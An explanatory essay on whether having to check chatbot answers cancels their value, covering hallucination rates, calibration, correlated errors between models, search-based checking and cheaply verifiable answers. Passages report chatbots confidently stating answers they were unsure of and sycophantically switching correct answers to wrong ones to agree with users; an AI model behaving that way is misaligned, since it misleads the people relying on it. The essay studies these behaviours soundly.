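# Calibrating trust in chatbots: whether having to check the answers removes the value of the tool

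## The argument that checking every answer leaves a chatbot with no value

Widely used chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are statistical systems trained on enormous quantities of text. Their answers are often useful but sometimes wrong, so the companies advise users to check them. But a user who has to check every answer independently could, it seems, have skipped the chatbot and gone straight to the source she checks it against. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar, has put a version of this checking argument to lawyers under the name "verification-value paradox", but it applies to anyone who asks a chatbot for a fact.

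The technology analyst Benedict Evans encountered this problem in February 2025, when OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and compiles a report with sources. In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans examined OpenAI's own sample report from the product page because it covered smartphones, a market he knew well. He looked at one number in a table that put Japan's smartphone market at 69% iOS (Apple's iPhone software) and 31% Android.

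It cited two sources. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share because iPhone owners use their phones more, yet even Statcounter had not shown 69% for over a year. Statista republishes other firms' data. After some trouble, Evans traced its figures to the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which had 63% Android and 36% iOS, nearly the reverse of the table. Kantar's numbers moved by up to 20 percentage points from month to month, which is odd for a count of the phones people own, and a survey by a Japanese regulator found about 53% Android and 47% iOS. Evans had gone through four sources to check one cell of the table. If he had to do the same for every number, he wrote, the table "hasn't saved me any time", and he might as well do the work himself. He added that a later model that got 91% of the table right instead of 85% would not help him, a claim that depends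 on how serious each error is.

Evans made the point more sharply in an earlier essay, *Are better models better?*, where he asked ChatGPT how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number, then a different wrong number with a link to the correct census document, and it kept failing even when he supplied the document and explained where to look. The wrong answers bothered him less than having no way to tell they were wrong without doing all the work himself.

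### Why chatbots make fluent mistakes

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, at each step choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. The likely continuation is usually true when the training text repeats a fact many times, but when the fact appears once or not at all, the model still writes an equally fluent and confident-sounding sentence, even though it may be false. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations. Web search helps because the model can draw on the pages it finds, but Deep Research searched the web and still gave a figure for Japan that its sources did not contain.

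The way developers score their models makes this worse. BrainAI Pro's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarises OpenAI's September 2025 argument that tests that count only correct answers reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never scores worse. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, the guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. Penalties therefore reduce guessing but don't eliminate it, since a model that followed the one-point rule perfectly would still answer questions on which it had a 49% chance of being wrong.

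The companies deal with the remaining errors with a standing notice. The line under ChatGPT's text box has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic's version for Claude has read "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." OpenAI's wording leaves users to decide what is important, while Anthropic's covers every response. The checking argument assumes that users follow this broader advice literally. Neither notice explains how to check, and because the same words appear under every answer, they don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether such notices change what people do is a question for experiments.

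### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the checking argument has four premises.

1. Some of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and nothing marks the wrong ones.
2. The user must therefore check each answer independently, by a route whose errors the chatbot neither causes nor shares.
3. An independent check costs about as much as finding the answer without the chatbot.
4. A tool that saves its user no cost has no value.

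It follows that the chatbot has no value, and even that using it wastes time. Let *c* be the time it takes to find an answer by other means, *v* the time it takes to check one, and *a* the time it takes to ask the chatbot and read its answer. The chatbot saves its user *c* − (*a* + *v*). If *v* equals *c* (premise 3), the saving is −*a*, so the user loses the time she spent on the chatbot.

This argument, which Evans makes, is about the effort of checking, so an easy enough check would defeat it. People easily confuse it with a second argument, which easy checks don't answer. Suppose Evans could have looked up the regulator's survey with no effort at all. After reading it, he would believe that about 47% of Japanese smartphones were iPhones, whether the chatbot's table had given 69%, 36% or 47%. The chatbot's answer would therefore have added no information. This information version of the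 argument doesn't depend on how much effort checking takes, but it does require the check to be decisive, so that the chatbot's answer can no longer affect what he believes. Much checking isn't decisive. Evans was still unsure after he found Kantar's figure, because it swings by 20 points.

Both versions of the argument depend on Premise 1, because a user with an infallible chatbot would have no reason to check its answers. Premise 1 claims that the chatbot makes errors and that nothing marks those errors. Measurement can test this premise more directly than the others.

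### How often current models are wrong

A chatbot's error rate depends on the questions, whether it can search the web, and what the testers count as an error.

The company Artificial Analysis tests factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A model's net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rises with each correct answer, falls with each wrong one, and stays the same when the model declines to answer. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right, but its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong and left only about 10% unanswered or partly answered. The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left about 37% without a full answer. Among the questions each model answered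 either correctly or incorrectly, the error rate was about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Those two figures are far apart for models so close in rank, and the headline numbers do not show the gap. Most of what separates Gemini 4 Carbon's top score of 54 from 100 is questions it declined, and a declined question cannot mislead anyone. Tom's Hardware, in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, which is too pessimistic for a user deciding whether to check. The "hallucination rate" on the same test is also easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to get right. The Decoder, a news site, reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which means that Opus 5 gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that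 half of all its answers were false.

Both sets of figures come from hard questions, which the models answer from memory. When Artificial Analysis revised its test, it removed the questions that most models had mastered. Everyday use is easier, but the evidence on it comes mainly from the companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical safety report on its flagship model of September 2026, describes a test of factual accuracy on real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of personal details, in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counted how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI gave the rates only in a chart and warned that they are much higher than in ordinary use, because it had picked conversations prone to error. Anka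 Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The card is good evidence that errors have become rarer from one model to the next, but it does not reliably show how often a user will meet one.

According to the site Aigazine, OpenAI reported in late 2025 that 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be true because a response contains many claims. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would put at least one error in about 6% of responses with seven or eight claims, and in about a third of tables with fifty figures. The risk of an error is therefore much higher for a reader who wants a whole table, as Evans did, than for one who wants a single fact.

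Errors can also become more common after an update. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version of three weeks before on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model. Plus and Pro subscribers kept a different main model. Someone with a fairly accurate sense in mid-October of how far to trust the free version would have trusted it slightly too much by November. Frequent releases make it harder to keep that sense up to date. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three big American developers released new flagship models within ten days that month.

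Older figures can mislead in the other direction. In a 2025 study organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Critics of chatbots still quote the 45%, but it includes faulty sourcing as well as false statements, and the assistants' makers have since replaced the models that were tested.

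### Whether anything marks the errors

The second half of premise 1 is less secure than the first. Models sometimes signal doubt by declining to answer or by hedging. When Evans asked Claude his elevator question, it warned that it would probably hallucinate and refused to answer. He concluded that language models are bad at identifying when a given answer is wrong but good at identifying the kinds of questions they tend to get wrong. If so, these signals give the user some indication of which answers are unreliable.

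How much checking a user can skip depends on how often the chatbot is wrong when it doesn't express doubt. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model a multilingual factual test without web search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's unofficial digest of the company's results, reports that the model replied "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and answered 12.1% incorrectly. The digest calls the model well calibrated, and the model had the lowest share of wrong answers among those compared. Even so, a user who trusted every answer other than "Unsure" would have been wrong roughly 27% of the time.

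Models can also get worse in this respect. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". This is a clear example of the unmarked error in premise 1, since some sign of doubt existed inside the system but did not reach the user. Anthropic noted that a later model, Mythos 5.1, declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, so by that measure the extra answers brought no gain, and they left users with more errors to find.

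Some errors that users could once catch easily have become rare. The best known is the invented academic reference, which anyone could expose by looking for the article. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*, describes an analysis that repeated the tests behind 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models almost never cited nonexistent works. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, pointed out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones. If the finding holds, it is an improvement, but it also removes a sign that the rest of an answer may be wrong. Users get no such warning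 when a real reference appears beside a number it does not support, which is what Evans found in the Japan table.

A weaker form of premise 1 therefore holds. Errors are common enough to matter on hard questions and in long answers, and the models flag only some of them.

### Where Evans thinks the argument fails

In both essays, Evans limits his complaint to questions that have a definite right answer and for which the user does not already have the data. He finds chatbots very useful for other tasks. In some, a mistake does no harm or there is no wrong answer, as with a few hundred words of copy for a new product. In others, mistakes are easy to see and fix, as in a draft email, or easy to test for, as in software. He compares the technology to having a hundred interns, whose work would need checking and would sometimes be bad, but who would still save a great deal of labour.

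If errors are harmless, the user doesn't need to check each answer, so premise 2 fails. Premise 3 fails if errors are easy to see, because checking then takes much less effort than doing the work. Evans gives an example from his own field. He says that for a 20-page report on a subject he knows deeply, Deep Research would turn a couple of days' work into a couple of hours, with time to correct all the mistakes. Yet he also knew the subject of the Japan table deeply. He could see at a glance that Statcounter and Statista were poor sources, but he still had to look up the 69% figure to learn that it was wrong.

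## What an answer adds if it will be checked anyway

The information version of the checking argument is correct in its pure form. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a shop opens on Sundays, then phones the shop. If the person who picks up is never wrong, and the user would have made the same call whatever the chatbot's answer, she ends up with the belief she would have had without the chatbot.

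A chatbot's answer adds nothing if the check is infallible and the answer doesn't shape it, but real checks seldom meet both conditions. If the check can be wrong, the answer is further evidence. If the answer shapes the check, it affects what the user finds, even when the check is infallible.

### When the check can be wrong

Suppose the two answers to a yes/no question are equally likely at the start, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the check is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 such questions, both are right on 855 (0.9 × 0.95) and both are wrong on 5 (0.1 × 0.05). Only the chatbot is right on 45, and only the check is right on 95.

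So they agree on 860 questions, and the answer they share is right on 855 of them. They differ on 140, and the chatbot is right on 45 of those. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same results:

P(right | they agree) = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.855 / 0.860 ≈ 99.4%

P(chatbot right | they differ) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

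A user who had only the check would be 95% sure on every question. If she also has the chatbot's answer, she can be 99.4% sure on most questions and only 68% sure on the rest.

A defender of the checking argument can reasonably reply that the check is more reliable than the chatbot, so the user should side with the check whenever the two differ. She then accepts the same answers as she would without the chatbot, and is right on 950 questions out of 1,000 either way. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much it improves the expected result of a decision. Evidence that could not change what a person does has no value in this sense, even if it changes her confidence.

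But the reply assumes that the user has to stop after one check. Suppose that a wrong answer would waste ten hours of her work, and that a third source, which settles the matter, takes an hour to consult. With the check alone, she has a 5% chance of losing ten hours, or half an hour on average, so consulting the third source isn't worth an hour. If she also has the chatbot's answer, she can consult the third source only on the 14% of questions where the chatbot and the check differ, even if she would never prefer the chatbot's answer to the check's. This takes 8.4 minutes per question on average, and the errors that the chatbot and the check share add another 3. Her average loss falls from 30 minutes to about 11, plus the time it takes to ask the chatbot.

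If her check is weaker, the chatbot's answer can also change which answer she accepts. If a quick look at some search results is right only 80% of the time and the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the chatbot will be right in 69% of the cases where the two disagree, so she should accept its answer in those cases.

The figure Evans found for the iPhone's share in Japan could also have been wrong, so another independent estimate would have been useful. An estimate from a chatbot that had misreported the same sources would not have helped.

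### Answers that tell the user where to look

Suppose a doctor has a patient whose symptoms fit many conditions, and a chatbot suggests a rare disease the doctor hadn't considered. There is a blood test for the disease that is never wrong. Once she has the result, the chatbot's suggestion adds nothing to it, as the information version claims. But without the suggestion, she wouldn't have ordered the test. The argument compares her beliefs after the test with and without the chatbot's answer, so it assumes she orders the test either way.

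A search term or the name of a paper can help in the same way. A tenant who asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit might learn from the chatbot which statute governs deposits, and then rely only on the text of the statute. The chatbot can be useful here even if it misstates the law. The decline in invented references helps too, since a real paper can answer the user's question even if the chatbot has summarised it badly. Such pointers provide the same information regardless of how much effort checking takes, although the amount of work they save does depend on that effort.

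### How much information an answer carries

Information theory makes it possible to measure what an answer adds. An answer carries information about a question to the extent that it depends on the truth, so that a different truth would probably have produced a different answer. The unit is the bit, and a yes/no question with even odds starts with one bit of uncertainty. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the uncertainty that remains after the user has heard it is

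H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

On a question with two equally likely answers, which starts with one bit of uncertainty, a source that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so its answer provides the other 0.53. A source that is right half the time provides no information, because a coin flip would do as well. A source that is always wrong provides a full bit if the user knows it is always wrong, because she can reverse every answer. This works only when there are two possible answers. On a question with four equally likely options, which starts with two bits of uncertainty, an answer that is always wrong rules out one option and provides only 0.42 bits.

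A check reduces what the chatbot's answer can add. After a check that is right 95% of the time, 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, and the 90% chatbot's answer reduces this to 0.17. The answer provides 0.53 bits by itself, but only about 0.12 bits to someone who has already checked. This figure gets closer to zero as the check improves, and at zero, the information version of the claim that checking removes the tool's value is true.

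### Chatbots that echo the user

A chatbot can be fairly accurate and still give its user no information. Suppose a user answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and her chatbot always repeats the view she has expressed. The chatbot is also right 80% of the time, and a stranger would get 0.28 bits of information from each of its answers. The user gets none because she could have predicted each answer.

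Sycophancy is the tendency of models to agree with their users at the expense of truth. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model changes a right answer to a wrong one when the user pushes back, from progressive sycophancy, in which it changes a wrong answer to a right one. The progressive form lowers the error rate, but if the user has offered no argument, the corrected answer only repeats her own opinion.

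*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises 2025 measurements by other researchers. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Wang and colleagues tested simple statements of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

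The average from Wang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a chatbot's agreement should have raised a user's confidence. Even if the models always agreed with users who were right, agreement was only about 1.6 times as likely when the user was right as when she was wrong (1 / 0.637). A user who began 50% sure should therefore have ended about 61% sure. Agreement from an independent source that is right 90% of the time would have taken her to 90%. Newer models may well do better, but the example shows how much a habit of agreeing reduces the information in an answer.

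Batista and Griffiths also prove that sycophancy can mislead a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know about it. Their imaginary user has some initial evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, p(*h* | *d*₀). She picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and mentions it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore this and reply with an example drawn from the world. A sycophantic one replies with an example, *d*₁, of the kind she would see if *h*\* were true. She takes it for fresh evidence and revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have mentioned and the examples she might have received, her new probabilities equal her old ones:

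E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀)

A large group of such users would therefore get no closer to the truth, but each would become more confident in the hypothesis she had mentioned, because every new example fits it.

An experiment tested the prediction on 557 people with a puzzle adapted from the psychologist Peter Wason. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and between rounds GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the sequences came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by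 56.8 points.

The puzzle was abstract, the stakes were low, and Batista and Griffiths had not planned the comparison with random sequences. One planned comparison, between chatbots instructed to confirm or to contradict people's guesses, showed a clear effect on confidence but no statistically significant effect on finding the rule (8.4% against 14.1%). Still, the experiment shows a weakness in the advice to check every answer. The sequences that misled people obeyed the true rule, so a participant who checked each one would have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in which examples the chatbot chose.

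### Why a second source must be independent

The 99.4% figure for agreement between a chatbot and a check depends on their errors being independent. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. The second copy is bound to agree with the first, so its agreement is no evidence that the reports are true.

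Most second sources fall between a copy and a fully independent check. If two independent sources each answer yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so when they agree there is a 1.2% chance (1 in 82) that they are wrong. If the second source instead copies the first one's answer half the time and otherwise forms its own independently, both are right on 85.5% of questions and both are wrong on 5.5%, so the chance that they are wrong when they agree rises to 6% (5.5 in 91).

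| The second source | Chance of error when the two agree | Share of the first source's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| is independent | 1.2% | 90% |
| repeats the first half the time | 6% | 45% |
| always repeats the first | 10% | 0% |

If the second source sometimes copies the first, the two disagree less often, but each disagreement is just as strong a sign that the first is wrong. They differ on 18% of questions if they are independent and on 9% if the second copies the first half the time. In both cases, the first source is wrong in half of the disagreements.

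*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for testing several models on the same application, draws the same contrast. Because models share training data and defaults, their agreement is weak evidence that an output is correct, but their disagreement is a strong reason to look more closely. In the project it describes, the first faulty translation to go unnoticed was discovered when a second model, added for cost reasons, produced something different. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using disagreement to detect errors that a model makes with full confidence, which measures of its own uncertainty cannot reveal. A second model might therefore mark some of the errors that premise 1 describes as unmarked.

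### Language models that make the same mistakes

Asking the same model the same question again adds little independent evidence that its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, answered each question fifty times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options each. In 77% of cases the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Those consistent answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for the model's most frequent answer across all cases. Newer models make fewer errors, but repetition alone cannot expose an error that a model makes consistently.

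A different model is a better check, though its errors are far from independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one, compared with the 13% and 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options.

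Some of this excess may come from the questions, since models that have little in common can choose the same wrong option when it looks plausible. But models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

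More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs with a known right choice, the models were 91–93% accurate. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. A source that copies another half the time has an error correlation of 0.5 with it.

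The three judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two such judges are each right 92% of the time, an answer they agree on still has roughly a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 8% for one judge alone and under 1% for two independent judges. The second judge would contradict only about 40% of the first one's errors.

Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, the three models together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

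Choosing a model from another company made little difference. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models. Errors were nearly unrelated (0.07) only when a leading model was paired with a small one that anyone can download. But a check also needs to be accurate, and the small models were right only about 66% of the time. A panel that combined them with the leading models reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, slightly less than the 93.3% of the GPT, Claude and Grok trio.

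A vote among many models can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told which model had it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were also correlated, at 0.77 on average, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

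Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that Chen's statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. A user can't find the right answer to such a problem by asking another model. Disagreement between the models might still alert her to an error, because Chen's count doesn't require them to have given the same wrong answer.

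Results look much better when only shared wrong answers count. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families agreed on an answer that was marked wrong for none of 530 mathematics problems and 6 of 198 GPQA problems. In two of the six, the answer was right but the automatic marking failed to recognise it. In another, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same energy per gram, which many users would not count as an error.

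Faulty marking of this kind makes models look more alike than they are, because several models that answered correctly all count as wrong. It can explain a larger share of the supposed errors when the models are more accurate, so the correlations between today's best models may be somewhat overstated. In the genuine failures, however, the models' answers all relied on the same assumption, and a fifth model trained on similar text might well have relied on it too.

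### Searches that lead back to the claim

A user who checks a chatbot's claim with a web search often takes her search terms from the claim itself, so the search may be less independent than it seems in comparison with a second chatbot.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on how searching online affects people's judgments of news articles. In the first, 3,006 Americans judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. A randomly chosen group who were encouraged to search online before judging were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly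 called a false article false, 17.6% changed their verdict to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed their verdict to false. The effect also appeared with articles three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had time to respond, and with articles about COVID-19.

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and the results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose Google results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. The results depended heavily on the wording of the search. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% of other searches. Even after the researchers removed the original article from the results, the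 figures were 57% and 18%.

One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable source, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so people who searched for it mostly found sources that repeated the claim.

The fifth experiment did not randomise the quality of the results, and people who paste in headlines may differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs. Searching also made people in that experiment more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points, compared with 10.7 for false ones, so to some extent it made them readier to believe what they had read. Searching doesn't always mislead. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible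 after an internet search, although they had not found them very credible to begin with. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which tested people on a chatbot's answers, consulting further AI sources predicted accuracy but web search did not.

None of these experiments measured what happens when people paste a chatbot's answer into a search engine, but the danger is much the same. The doctor in the earlier example could safely take her idea from a chatbot because a blood test gives the same result whoever suggested it, but search results depend on the words in the query. Someone who searches for "Japan smartphones 69% iOS" will probably find more pages that repeat the figure than someone who searches for "smartphone market share Japan". People who check this way may also count one source twice. In Evans's case, Statista had republished Kantar's data, so if he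 had found the same number on both sites, both would have come from Kantar.

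## Whether checking an answer costs less than finding it

For a single factual question, premise 3 describes roughly the longest that checking needs to take. A user can always find the answer herself and compare it with the chatbot's, so her checking time *v* never needs to be more than *c*, the time it takes to find the answer by other means, plus a moment for the comparison. Premise 3 therefore holds only if there is no quicker way to check, and for many questions there is one.

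### Problems with answers that are easy to check

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and sudoku is one of his examples. The solver fills in a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3 by 3 boxes contains all the digits from 1 to 9. A hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but you can check a finished grid in a few minutes, without any skill, by looking through its 27 groups of nine digits and comparing it with the printed clues.

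In factoring, the difference can be large enough that internet security depends on it. Someone who wants the prime factors of 8,633 can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, succeeding at the 24th prime, 89. Someone who already has the answer, 89 × 97, needs one multiplication to check it. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that with two prime factors of 1,000 digits each, a computer can check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible.

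NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this sudoku, of whatever size, have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid proves the "yes". P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve quickly in the same sense, and all of them are also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so that their answers are quick to check but not to find, though nobody has proved it.

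Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short proofs only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a misprinted one has none. Cook says it is hard to know whether you have looked hard enough. Some easy problems also have no asymmetry between solving and checking. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as computing it.

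### Checking a matrix product

In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method that checks a long calculation for a small fraction of the effort of doing it. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two square matrices A and B with *n* rows and *n* columns, the standard method combines each row of A with each column of B. That takes *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the product, or *n*³ in all. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, this is a billion multiplications. (Faster methods exist, but the best of them still take longer than the check.)

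Suppose someone claims that the product is C. Freivalds' check has three steps.

1. Toss a coin *n* times to make a random column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(B*r*), which equals (AB)*r*, without ever computing AB.
3. Multiply C by *r* and compare. If the two columns differ, C is wrong.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes *n*² multiplications, and each round does this three times, so a round takes about 3 million multiplications.

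One round can miss an error that another catches. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the claimed C has 13 in place of the 12. If the coins give *r* = (1, 0), then B*r* = (2, 1), and A(B*r*) and C*r* are both (4, 10), so the check misses the error. If they give *r* = (0, 1), then A(B*r*) = (6, 12) but C*r* = (6, 13), so the check catches it. The check also catches the error with (1, 1) but not with (0, 0), so it works for two of the four possible columns.

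A wrong product never does better than this. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry *d* that isn't zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of D*r* is then *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that depend on the other coins. However those coins fall, switching *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by *d*, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong C therefore passes a round with a probability of at most 1/2. After *k* rounds with fresh coins, the probability is at most

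(1/2)ᵏ

Twenty rounds of checking reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million. They take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the billion needed to compute the product.

The coin tosses are unrelated to whatever went wrong in producing C, so it makes no difference whether C came from a chatbot or a broken calculator. A second language model usually lacks this independence. An older check of ordinary multiplication shows why the random column matters. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes "casting out nines", which al-Khwarizmi included in his book on algebra and German schools used to teach. The user adds up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. For 37 × 48 = 1,776, the factors reduce to 1 and 3 and the product reduces to 3. Since 1 × 3 = 3, the answer passes. But 1,767 also reduces to 3, so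 it passes too. The check always misses two swapped digits in the product, because a swap changes a number by a multiple of nine. Repeating it doesn't help, whereas each new round of Freivalds' method may catch an error that earlier rounds missed.

### Answers that come with a proof

Freivalds' check requires no evidence from whoever produced the answer, but other checks take little work only if the answer comes with some. A certifying algorithm, as McConnell and colleagues define it, returns a "witness" with each result, which the user or a simple second program can use to confirm that that particular result is right.

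Suppose a host wants to seat her guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. An ordinary program might output only "possible" or "impossible", and she would have to trust it. A certifying program backs up "possible" with a seating plan, which she can check against her list of quarrels. It backs up "impossible" with a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, but because their number is odd, the last would sit at the same table as the first, with whom he has also quarrelled. The host can see that this ring rules out every plan without knowing how the program found it, or even that such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible.

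Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this idea through a bug. In 1991 their software library, LEDA, gained a program that tested whether a network could be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them a network that had failed the test, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the mistake. The programmer had wrongly implemented a method that was well known to be correct. McConnell and colleagues note that users had accepted the program's answers partly because the method was known to be correct.

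Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check. A network that can't be drawn without crossing lines always contains one of two small patterns: five points that all connect to one another, or two groups of three points in which every point connects to all three in the other group. These connections may pass through other points. Mehlhorn and Näher's new program pointed out the pattern. At first it was much slower than the old program on large networks, because its running time grew with the square of the network's size rather than in proportion to it. They later found a way to produce the proof in proportional time too. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 algorithms that justify their answers this way, called certifying algorithms, and argue that only these are satisfactory for complex tasks.

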